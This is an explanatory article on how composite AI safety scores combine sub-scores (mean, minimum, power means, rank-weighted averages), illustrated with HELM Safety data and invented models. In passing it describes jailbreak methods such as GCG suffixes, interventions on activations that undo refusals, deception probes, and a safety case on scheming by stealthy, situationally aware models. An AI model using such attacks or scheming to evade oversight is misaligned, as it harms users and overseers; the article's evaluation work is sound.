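# Composite safety scores that take the minimum, and the combination of behavioural and representational evidence

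## What a composite safety score is made of

A composite safety score is a single number that an evaluator computes from several safety measurements of one AI system. The technique is older than AI safety. Statisticians build composite indicators to compare countries on matters such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for building them.

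A developer about to release a language model usually knows what share of harmful requests the model refuses, how often attackers get past those refusals, how often the model lies under pressure, and how easily a small change to its internal computations undoes its safety training. These results may disagree, but the developer must still decide whether to release the model, and an outside body that publishes a league table must still rank it against other models. If one model does at least as well as another on every measurement, and better on at least one, it clearly ranks higher. Often neither does, and then the order depends on how the evaluator combines the measurements.

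### From measurements to one number

Each distinct property that a safety evaluation measures is an *axis*. A higher raw result can be better on one axis, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests, and worse on another, such as attackers' success rate. Raw results on different axes also come in different units. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, estimates in dollars what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model, which means getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks despite its safeguards. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

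An evaluator cannot sensibly average $14,000 with a refusal rate of 96%, so the raw measurements first need *normalisation*, which is conversion to a common scale, usually 0 to 1 with 1 best. An attack success rate of 8% is easy to normalise, since subtracting it from 1 gives 0.92. For the dollar figure, someone has to decide what sum counts as a 1, which takes judgement about attackers as well as calculation. The normalised result on one axis is a *sub-score*, and the full list of a system's sub-scores is its *score profile*.

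An *aggregator* is the rule that turns a score profile into a composite score. The most familiar is the mean. A weighted mean multiplies each sub-score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The minimum is the smallest sub-score, and the axis it comes from is the *lowest axis*. The geometric and harmonic means lie between the mean and the minimum, pulling the result towards the low sub-scores.

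A composite score can rank systems, or it can help to decide whether a system is acceptable. To decide acceptability, the evaluator also needs a *pass mark*, the value that a sub-score or composite score must reach. The two uses can be separated. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, allows a composite score to rank systems only after each has separately met its safety constraints.

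Scoring is *compensatory* when a high sub-score can make up for a low one. Every weighted mean works this way, and its weights determine how much of one sub-score makup for a loss in another. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, reports a supplementary score of (5 × safety + completion) / 6, where completion measures how well the agent gets its tasks done. A drop of 0.01 in safety therefore lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.05 in completion. Gemini 4 has a slightly lower safety figure than GPT 6.1 Sol (0.982 against 0.991), but its higher completion (0.942 against 0.884) more than makes up for this, giving it a combined score of 0.976 against 0.973. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

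Scoring is *conjunctive* when every axis has to be good enough and none can make up for another. An evaluator can set a separate pass mark for each axis. Setting one pass mark on the minimum is equivalent to setting that same mark on every axis, since the smallest sub-score reaches, say, 0.6 exactly when all of them do.

### Testing what a model does

Most sub-scores rest on *behavioural evidence*, which comes from a model's outputs and actions. Evaluators usually send the model a fixed set of prompts, record its replies and have a judge mark each one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreaking evaluation as having a set of harmful requests, a target system with particular settings, an attack and a judge. The attack rewrites each request, for instance by adding a suffix that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure".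 The judge returns 1 if the reply meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The *attack success rate* is the fraction of attacks that get a 1. To measure refusal of plain harmful requests, the evaluator leaves out the rewriting and counts refusals.

Neither count can be worked out from the other, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something useless or silly, and whether that is a success for the attacker depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models gave under GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to the request. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four different GPT-4o prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first author's hand labels gave similar rates for the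 two models, 4.2% and 5.0%, but OpenAI's moderation classifier made Llama-3 look clearly more vulnerable to the attack. The classifier had flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the hand labels did not count as successes, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a one-shot rate, with one reply per prompt, from rates that use the most successful of many replies. If an attack works on 5% of tries and the tries are independent, it works at least once in twenty tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both figures can be reported as "the attack success rate", and normalisation turns them into sub-scores of 0.95 and 0.36 for the same model.

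Honesty needs a different set-up, because a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes one test, MASK, which checks whether a model keeps expressing its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it not to. MASK's score is a rate of lying, so lower is better, and the evaluator has to reverse it before combining it with other scores.

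### Reading and changing what happens inside

*Representational evidence* comes from a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly pieces of words, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each token at every layer. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can save these numbers and look for patterns that correlate with a property of interest, such as whether a request is harmful.

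The standard tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that the evaluator trains to read a property from the activations. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, gives about as simple a recipe as there is:

1. Run 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through the model and save the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction in the space of activations.
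3. For a new prompt, multiply its activations with that direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. A higher total means that the prompt looks more like the harmful group.

This is a *linear* probe because its output is a weighted sum of the activations. Other choices are possible at each step. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) looks for deception in answers, so it takes the activations at the last token of the model's reply, by which point the model has already answered honestly or deceptively. It fits the weights by logistic regression and compares the probe with a classifier that sees only the words, which tests whether the activations add any information.

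Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Across twelve small models, Llorente-Saguer's method averaged 0.975, and a version that tunes the direction further averaged 0.982.

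AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a probe in use needs one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines a guardrail probe as flagging any prompt whose score reaches a threshold. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm, the simple recipe caught 71% of harmful prompts and the tuned one 80%. An evaluator could therefore honestly enter either 0.98, the AUROC, or 0.80 as the sub-score for the same probe. Both figures measure how well the probe sorts prompts, but the model may still answer a request it recognises as harmful. Probes can nevertheless be useful in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they usefully complement classifiers without access to the model's internals in detecting cyber misuse, though both still have trouble when the inputs differ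 from the training data.

An *intervention test*, unlike a probe, changes the model's activations or weights by a limited amount and measures how its behaviour changes. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) uses two versions. In one, the evaluator adds a vector of capped length to the activations at a chosen layer and counts how often the model then complies with harmful requests. In the other, the evaluator trains the model on harmful examples and counts the steps until its compliance rate reaches a set level. The second version measures speed because enough harmful training eventually makes any small open-weight model comply. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposes both kinds of change as a complement to tests that vary only the prompt.

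### Three invented models

Suppose an evaluator has measured three models on four axes. The first sub-score is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model refuses. The second is one minus the attack success rate, counting only requests that the model refuses when they are plainly worded. The third is the share of the model's answers that are honest when it is under pressure to lie. The fourth, internal robustness, is the share of normally refused requests that the model still refuses after an intervention pushes its activations by a limited amount. All the figures are invented.

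| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Internal robustness | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Mean** | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.785 |
| **Minimum** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Model A behaves well in every test of its outputs, but a modest change to its activations undoes most of its refusals. Model C refuses less than a third of harmful requests, but the refusals it does make are very hard to undo, so it scores 0.95 and 0.96 on the second and fourth axes. Model B is middling throughout.

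No model matches or beats another on all four axes, so their ranking depends on the aggregator. By the mean, C ranks first, A second and B last. By the minimum, B ranks first and A and C tie, although A's lowest score is on internal robustness and C's is on refusal.

The choice between the mean and the minimum also affects release decisions. If the pass mark is 0.60, all three models pass on the mean, but only B passes on the minimum. If it is 0.75, only A and C pass on the mean, and no model passes on the minimum.

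### HELM Safety

Real composites look much like this. One of the better known is HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, introduced in November 2024. It combines five existing benchmarks:

- HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help of many kinds.
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 short prompts that are obviously unsafe, meant as a low bar.
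- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
- AnthropicRedTeam, attempts by human testers to draw out harmful replies.
- XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A model loses points here for refusing too much as well as for refusing too little.

The BBQ sub-score is the share of correct answers. For the other four benchmarks, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in the first version) rate each reply, and HELM averages their ratings. All five sub-scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The composite is their unweighted mean, so HELM Safety is compensatory. Kaiyom and colleagues say it cannot certify a model as safe, since five benchmarks leave many risks uncovered.

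A benchmark's name does not always show which axis it measures. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry on version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard (81 models), HELM gives each HarmBench request to the model directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. HELM's HarmBench score therefore measures refusal of harmful requests more than resistance to adversarial prompts. The gap between the two can be large. When Kaiyom and colleagues added GCG attacks to the HarmBench prompts, scores fell by 25.9% on average; Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.63 to 0.28.

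Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards stay online but have taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute retrieved scores for eight companies' models on 31 May. Four of them appear below. The means are HELM's, and each minimum is the lowest figure in its row.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean | Minimum |
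|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same mean but very different component scores, and ranking them by their minimum reverses their order. Grok-4 is a starker case. In an earlier set of HELM scores, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved in November 2025, it averaged 0.84 but scored 0.40 on HarmBench.

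The table omits Gemini 3.1 Pro because its HELM entry is inconsistent. The entry gives 0.00 on BBQ and a mean of 0.87, but the five sub-scores average 0.70 when that zero is included. The other four average 0.87, so the zero probably marks a missing result that HELM left out of the mean. A composite that takes the minimum would be 0 if the zero is a real score and 0.75 if the result is missing.

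## Why take the minimum

Setting a pass mark for the minimum score is equivalent to setting the same mark for every axis, so a system passes only if it is good enough on all of them.

If each sub-score can only be 0 or 1, the minimum is a logical "and", because it equals 1 when every axis passes and 0 when any axis fails. For sub-scores in between, it is a graded "and", equal to the highest common pass mark that the system clears on all axes. In the invented example, Model B has a minimum of 0.70, so it clears any common mark up to 0.70 and none above. A reader couldn't work out that limit from its mean of 0.718. Model A has a higher mean, 0.778, but fails every common mark above 0.30.

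A single pass mark on the minimum applies the same standard to every axis. An evaluator might require 0.95 for refusal of harmful requests but only 0.70 for honesty, and no single mark on the minimum can express that. One remedy is to divide each sub-score by the mark for its own axis and take the minimum of the ratios, which is at least 1 exactly when every axis meets its own mark. Model B, with 0.72 on refusal and 0.74 on honesty, gets ratios of 0.76 and 1.06, so it fails on refusal.

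### What a weighted average lets through

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* contains a short proof that a weighted average can always hide a failure on an axis that matters. The paper calls this proposition compensatory masking. For any weighted average of two or more sub-scores, with positive weights that sum to 1, and any axis chosen as critical, with weight w, there are always two systems where the one with the higher average is worse on the critical axis.

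1. Give system X a 0 on the critical axis and a 1 on every other axis. Its weighted average is 1 − w.
2. Give system Y the same sub-score, b, on every axis. Its weighted average is b, whatever the weights are.
3. Choose b above 0 but below 1 − w. X now has the higher average, although Y beats it on the critical axis.

With four equal weights, X averages 0.75. If Y scores 0.70 on everything, it ranks below a system that fails one axis completely.

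The paper concludes that a composite score cannot by itself certify that a system meets a safety constraint. This holds for weighted averages at any pass mark that X can reach. But the proposition is about how two systems are ranked, and the minimum can rank them wrongly too. Suppose honesty is critical. One system scores 0.50 on honesty and 0.90 elsewhere, and another scores 0.90 on honesty but 0.40 on refusal. The minimum ranks the first system higher, 0.50 to 0.40, although it is less honest. Almost any rule in which a second axis affects the score will sometimes make the same error. The minimum does rule out a good composite score alongside a bad sub-score. A system with a minimum of 0.75 scores at least 0.75 on every axis, whereas X averages 0.75 with a zero on one axis.

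A weighted average can also exclude any system that scores 0 on an axis, if the pass mark is high enough. A system with a 0 on an axis of weight w can score up to 1 − w, so it can pass only if the pass mark is 1 − w or lower. With four equal weights, that means any mark up to 0.75. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks equally, so a model could score 0 on HarmBench and still pass at any mark up to 0.80.

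With four equally weighted axes, a pass mark just above 0.75 fails any system that scores zero on one axis, but a very low score can still pass. At a mark of 0.76, a system with three perfect sub-scores passes with 0.04 on the fourth. An evaluator who wants to fail every system with a sub-score below 0.60 needs a mark of 0.90, because a system with 0.60 on one axis and 1 on the other three averages 0.90. At that mark, a system with 0.60 on one axis passes only if it is perfect on all the others, and a system with 0.89 on every axis fails. With ten equally weighted axes, the same floor needs a mark of 0.96.

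Unequal weights help if only one axis needs protection. DEPUTYBENCH's supplementary score gives safety five sixths of the weight, so an agent with zero safety scores at most 0.17. At a pass mark of 0.90, no agent could pass with safety below 0.88, though one with perfect safety could pass with completion of 0.40. Weighting cannot protect several axes this way, because the weights have to sum to 1. With four axes, at least one has a weight of 0.25 or less, and an agent that scores zero on that axis can still pass if the pass mark is 0.75.

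### Minimum or product

The minimum is not the only graded "and". Multiplying the sub-scores also gives 1 when they are all 1 and 0 when any of them is 0, so the product gives every axis a veto too. Fuzzy logic, which deals with statements that can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, has a general name for such rules. As *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) defines the term, a *t-norm* (short for triangular norm) is a function that computes the conjunction of two truth values. *(S,N,T)-Implications* (2021) lists the four conditions that such a function T has to meet, and all four make sense for sub-scores:

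- T(x, y) = T(y, x). The order of the axes makes no difference.
- T(x, T(y, z)) = T(T(x, y), z). Nor does the grouping, so a rule for two sub-scores extends to any number.
- If a sub-score rises, the result does not fall.
- T(x, 1) = x. A perfect sub-score on one axis leaves the other sub-score as it was.

The mean breaks the last condition, since the mean of 0.30 and 1 is 0.65, not 0.30. The last two conditions together also imply that no t-norm can exceed the smaller sub-score. Lowering y from 1 to its actual value cannot raise the result, so T(x, y) is at most T(x, 1), which is x. By the same reasoning, it is at most y.

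Mathematicians call a t-norm T *idempotent* if T(x, x) = x, so that two equal sub-scores combine to that same score. The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm. To see why, let x and y be two sub-scores, with x no larger than y. T(x, y) is at most x, as the last paragraph showed. Because y is at least as large as x, T(x, y) is also at least T(x, x), which equals x by idempotence. So T(x, y) = x. *Lagrangian Fuzzy Dynamics of Physical and Non-Physical Systems* (2014) uses the same argument with the inequalities reversed to show that the maximum is the only idempotent graded "or".

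In *Position*, a paper on how evaluators combine scores for language models, Gilda and Gilda (2026) base part of their case for the minimum on this fact. In their terms, applying the same evidence twice doesn't change the result when you take the minimum. It changes the product considerably, as the first row below shows.

| Sub-scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.656 |
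| 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.498 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The minimum of four sub-scores of 0.90 is 0.90, and their product is 0.656. With ten such sub-scores, the minimum is still 0.90 but the product is only 0.35. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) notes the same advantage of idempotent conjunction, that truth values do not degrade as more propositions are added. This matters for a safety score because the number of axes depends partly on the evaluator's taste. If an evaluator splits one axis into two and the system scores 0.90 on both halves, the product falls even though the system's behaviour is the same.

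The other two rows show a more serious problem. The product ranks a system with 0.50 on one axis slightly above a system with 0.84 on all four. A zero on any axis makes the product zero, but above zero, high sub-scores can make up for a low one, much as they can in an average. A pass mark on the product still sets a floor for every sub-score, because the product never exceeds the minimum. But the sub-scores needed to pass again depend on the number of axes. A system that scores equally on every axis needs about 0.88 on each of four axes to reach a product of 0.60, or 0.95 on each of ten.

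The product is the right rule when the numbers are probabilities, the parts are independent, and the evaluator wants the chance that all of them work. Suppose a developer can stop an attack only if a classifier flags it, the alert reaches a member of staff, and that person cuts off the attacker's access in time. If each step works 90% of the time and the steps fail independently, the chain works 73% of the time (0.9³). Taking the minimum gives 90%, which is correct only if the steps always fail on the same occasions. If they never fail on the same occasion, the chain works 70% of the time. The minimum is therefore the highest possible chance that all the parts work, given how often each one does. It is stricter than an average, and Gilda and Gilda call it conservative for that reason, but no other t-norm gives a higher score.

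The difference is large in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building such arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) multiply the confidence in the subclaims when the subclaims are independent and together entail the claim. Where the reasoning is not deductive, they instead add up the doubts (1 minus each confidence), and they warn that this is often highly conservative. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to a small fragment of an argument that a model cannot help cyber attackers. The fragment has seven components, and by either method, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. They expect such figures to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Taking the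 minimum would require only 95% confidence in each component, but if the seven are independent, the probability that all of them hold is then only about 70%.

Most sub-scores in a composite are not probabilities of this kind. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and gives honest answers under pressure 94% of the time. The product, 0.893, is the chance that the model refuses one randomly chosen harmful request and honestly answers one unrelated question. Few if any decisions seem to depend on that number. A developer deciding on a release wants to know whether each rate is good enough, and the minimum shows this directly.

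### Serial and parallel axes

The case for the minimum assumes that the evaluator wants every axis to pass. Gilda and Gilda judge whether that is reasonable by how the axes depend on each other. Axes are *serial* when failure on one undermines the meaning of another. A factuality failure undermines coherence, because a coherently stated falsehood is still wrong, and a safety failure undermines helpfulness, because a helpful suggestion to commit a crime is still unsafe. Axes are *parallel* when they measure distinguishable aspects of a system that fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish on a multilingual benchmark. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum as the default for serial axes, and for parallel ones a probabilistic combination that gives credit for redundant evidence.

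In the worked example, a model scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The mean is 0.79, which suggests a competent system. The minimum, 0.41, seems a fairer summary because fluent and coherent falsehoods are of little use.

If two of the figures are swapped, so that factuality is 0.95 and fluency is 0.41, the minimum is still 0.41, but the argument for it no longer applies, because a clumsily worded truth is still true. Serial dependence runs in one direction, whereas the minimum treats all axes alike. The dependence justifies counting fluency for no more than factuality, but not the reverse. It is a good reason to distrust the mean, but it is not enough by itself to justify the minimum.

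Model C in the invented example fits the serial pattern well. Its score of 0.95 for resistance to adversarial prompts covers only the 30% of harmful requests that it refuses when they are plainly worded, so the score is accurate but leaves out the other 70%. Honesty and refusal, however, look parallel by Gilda and Gilda's test, because a model that lies under pressure may still refuse every request for help with a bomb. Taking their minimum therefore needs a different justification.

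The case for taking the minimum can rest on how harm happens. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Spanish, and 90% of its users write in English. If harmful requests arrive in the same proportions, the model refuses 95.2% of them. This weighted average is the right figure for estimating harm from ordinary use. But an attacker can choose to write in Spanish, and then the relevant figure is the lowest sub-score, 70%. This is true even if the Spanish failures don't change what the English score means. For safety axes, a better test therefore seems to be whether a failure on one axis is enough for harm, rather than whether it undermines the meaning of the others.

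Gilda and Gilda also consider the objection that the minimum is too conservative, since a model that excels on nine of ten axes can score no higher than its result on the tenth. They reply that the minimum is one end of a continuous family of rules, the ordered weighted averages, and that evaluators may choose another rule from the family if they declare it. The choice can change rankings greatly. On one HELM leaderboard of 54 models, no model is in the top five by both mean and minimum. For safety-critical uses, they defend the minimum, arguing that overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

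That defence depends on its claim about how much harm a failure does, which may be true of some axes and false of others. GLM 5.1's lowest score in the HELM Safety table is 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. If the model lost most of its points on harmless prompts, its minimum mostly measures a nuisance rather than a danger. That would be a strong objection to including XSTest, and the evaluator can meet it by reporting over-refusal separately and taking the minimum of the axes on which a failure is dangerous.

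### When harm needs two abilities at once

Some harms require several abilities together, and the minimum is the wrong rule for them. A model that lacks any one of these abilities cannot do the harm, but under the minimum it scores as safe only if it lacks all of them.

Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind in 2025 about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that it has since succeeded with Gemini 4. The argument concerns *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes its two branches:

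1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness. DeepMind supports this with existing literature and its own threat modelling.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either that level of stealth or sufficient situational awareness. The support here is the model's results on proxy tasks.

If both branches hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The second branch holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose an evaluator converts the test results into sub-scores, where 1 means that the model clearly lacks the ability, and gets 0.90 for stealth and 0.20 for situational awareness. The minimum is 0.20, which makes the model look dangerous. DeepMind's reasoning supports using the maximum, 0.90, because a model that cannot act covertly would be poor at scheming even if it understood its situation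 well.

Scoring the abilities themselves gives the same result. The model has 0.10 of the required stealth and 0.80 of the required awareness. Scheming needs both, so the model's ability to scheme is the graded "and" of the two, which is the smaller, 0.10. Its safety is 1 minus that, or 0.90. The maximum of the safety scores always equals 1 minus the minimum of the abilities. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) draws the corresponding distinction between arguments. In a *complementary* argument, each premise covers part of the claim, so the claim needs all of them. In an *alternative* argument, each premise supports the claim independently, as when both testing and formal verification indicate that a system is fit for use. Some confidence then remains even if one of the two is worthless.

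If the sub-scores are probabilities, the maximum is also the cautious choice. The chance that the model lacks stealth, situational awareness or both is at least as high as the chance that it lacks either one in particular. If the two abilities are independent, and the chances of lacking them are a and b, the chance of lacking at least one is a + b − ab. When a and b are both 50%, this is 75%, whereas the maximum is 50%. But it is doubtful that the abilities are independent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, treats both as products of the same reasoning abilities, so a model that gains one may well gain the other at about the same time. The more closely the two go together, the closer the true chance in this example is to 50%.

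The argument depends on the first branch, which the external reviewers dispute, citing disasters that involved no stealth, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. If one route to severe harm needs situational awareness but no stealth, a low score for stealth gives no protection on that route. In the example, the model's safety score is 0.90 on the route that needs both abilities and 0.20 on the route that needs only awareness. Since either route is enough for harm, the overall score is the lower of the two, 0.20. The general rule is to take the maximum safety score across the abilities each route requires, and then the minimum across the routes.

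Google's framework has much the same structure. It defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path, so a model that lacks any of them has not reached the level. A lower threshold, for misalignment, likewise requires both stealth and situational awareness, although stealth here means only the ability to get around basic oversight. Reaching any one threshold, however, is enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk, and Google deems a model's risk acceptable without further mitigation only if the model has reached none of them.

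## Averages that punish a low score

A high sub-score can fully offset a low one under the arithmetic mean, but not at all under the minimum. Other rules fall between the two. They allow some compensation, but as a sub-score falls, each further drop usually takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset. Several recent designs for scoring AI systems use one of these rules, most often the geometric mean.

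### Power means

Most of the rules in between belong to one family, the *power means*. For n sub-scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The evaluator raises each sub-score to the power p, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/p to return to the original scale. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it is the *harmonic mean*, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. A low sub-score has a large reciprocal (3.33 for 0.30, against 1.05 for 0.95), so it counts for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of the n sub-scores.

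When the exponent p is strongly negative, only the lowest sub-score matters much. Model A in the invented example scores 0.95, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.30. Raised to the power −10, 0.30 becomes about 169,000, while the other three scores raised to the same power add up to less than 6. The power mean is 0.345, and it approaches the minimum, 0.30, as p goes to minus infinity.

| Rule | p | Model A | Model B | Model C |
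|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.785 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.612 | 0.717 | 0.615 |
| Power mean | −10 | 0.345 | 0.716 | 0.345 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Model B's score hardly changes as p decreases because its sub-scores are nearly equal. It goes from last place to first because the other two models' scores fall below it. C leads until p falls to about 0.08, and any exponent between about 0.15 and 1 gives the same order as the arithmetic mean. An evaluator who picked p = 0.5 as a compromise would change the scores but not the ranking.

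Even by the geometric mean, B leads C by just 0.007, although C refuses only 30% of plainly worded harmful requests. C would rank first if it refused 32%. With its other sub-scores unchanged, C outranks B if its refusal sub-score is above 0.03 by the arithmetic mean, 0.31 by the geometric mean, 0.42 by the harmonic mean and 0.70 by the minimum. The geometric mean is therefore much closer to the arithmetic mean than to the minimum here, although, like the minimum, it gives a total of zero if the score on any axis is zero.

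### What a developer gains by fixing the lowest axis

A developer who wants a better composite score will work on the axis that raises it fastest. The partial derivative measures this: it is the rate at which the composite rises when one sub-score rises and the others stay put. For a power mean it is

∂M_p/∂sᵢ = (1/n) × (M_p/sᵢ)^(1−p)

For Model A, it comes to the following.

| Rule | Internal robustness (0.30) | Refusal (0.95) |
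|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

Under the arithmetic mean, improving the high refusal score raises the developer's composite score as much as improving the low internal robustness score. Improving internal robustness raises the composite about three times as much as improving refusal under the geometric mean, and about ten times as much under the harmonic mean.

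The OECD makes the same point about countries in its handbook. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding one point to the second indicator raises the first country's geometric mean by 19% and the second country's by 4%. A country with a low score therefore has more reason to raise it.

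The minimum gives the strongest incentive to work on the lowest axis, but only until that axis reaches the second-lowest. Model B's lowest sub-score is 0.70, for resistance to adversarial prompts, and its internal robustness is 0.71. Once resistance improves by 0.01, the two are equal, and raising only one of them no longer changes the minimum. The geometric and harmonic means rise with an improvement on any axis.

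### Weighting sub-scores by rank

Gilda and Gilda use *ordered weighted averages* to answer the objection that the minimum is too conservative. These averages attach weights to ranks instead of axes. The evaluator sorts the sub-scores from highest to lowest, multiplies the first by w₁, the second by w₂ and so on, and adds the products. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum, putting it all on the highest gives the maximum, and equal weights give the arithmetic mean.

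Gilda and Gilda summarise a set of weights in a single *pessimism parameter*:

ρ = 1 − ((n−1)w₁ + (n−2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁) / (n−1)

ρ is 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the arithmetic mean and 0 for the maximum. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the larger weights on the lower sub-scores, have a ρ of 0.67. With these weights, model A scores 0.679, B 0.711 and C 0.685, so B ranks first, as it does by the geometric mean.

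Declaring ρ, as Gilda and Gilda ask evaluators to do, does not fully identify the rule. The arithmetic mean, the median, and the average of the highest and lowest sub-scores all have a ρ of 0.5, but they give Model A scores of 0.78, 0.93 and 0.625 respectively. The median would still be 0.93 even if A's internal robustness were zero. Evaluators should therefore publish the weights themselves.

Rank weights also differ from power means in how they treat a very low sub-score. With the weights above, each 0.01 lost on the lowest axis lowers the composite score by 0.004, whether that axis is at 0.60 or 0.06. If A's internal robustness fell to zero, A would still score 0.56.

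### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

The *Mazziotta–Pareto index*, which Italian statisticians developed for social indicators such as well-being, is the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for unevenness. It first rescales each indicator to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across all countries. If M is the mean of a country's rescaled indicators and S is their standard deviation, the index is M − S²/M.

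The formula gives 0.680 for A, 0.717 for B and 0.685 for C when applied directly to their sub-scores. This ranks the models in the same order as the geometric mean does. The penalty for imbalance is also easy to read, at 0.098 for A and almost nothing for B.

On a 0-to-1 scale, though, the formula has a serious flaw, because improving one sub-score can lower the index. A system with 0.20 on all four axes has no imbalance and scores 0.20. If it improves to 1 on one axis and stays at 0.20 on the others, its mean doubles to 0.40, but the penalty rises to 0.30 and the index halves to 0.10. This can happen only when a sub-score is more than one and a half times the system's mean. That is very unlikely with indicators that cluster around 100, but quite possible with safety sub-scores. A power mean never falls when a sub-score rises.

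### Why some designers stop short of the minimum

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test whether a model handles a moral dilemma consistently, whichever side it takes. Their score has four components:

- Stability. Rewording the scenario should not change what the model does.
- Monotonicity. As the stakes rise, the model may change its choice, but should not go back and forth.
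- Decisiveness. The model should not act one way half the time and the other way the rest.
- Pareto viability. If everyone involved prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model should take it.

They combine the four components with a geometric mean because they think a model that fails completely on any one component is not yet coherent enough to align with anything. If all four components are 0.80, the geometric mean is also 0.80, while the plain product is about 0.41.

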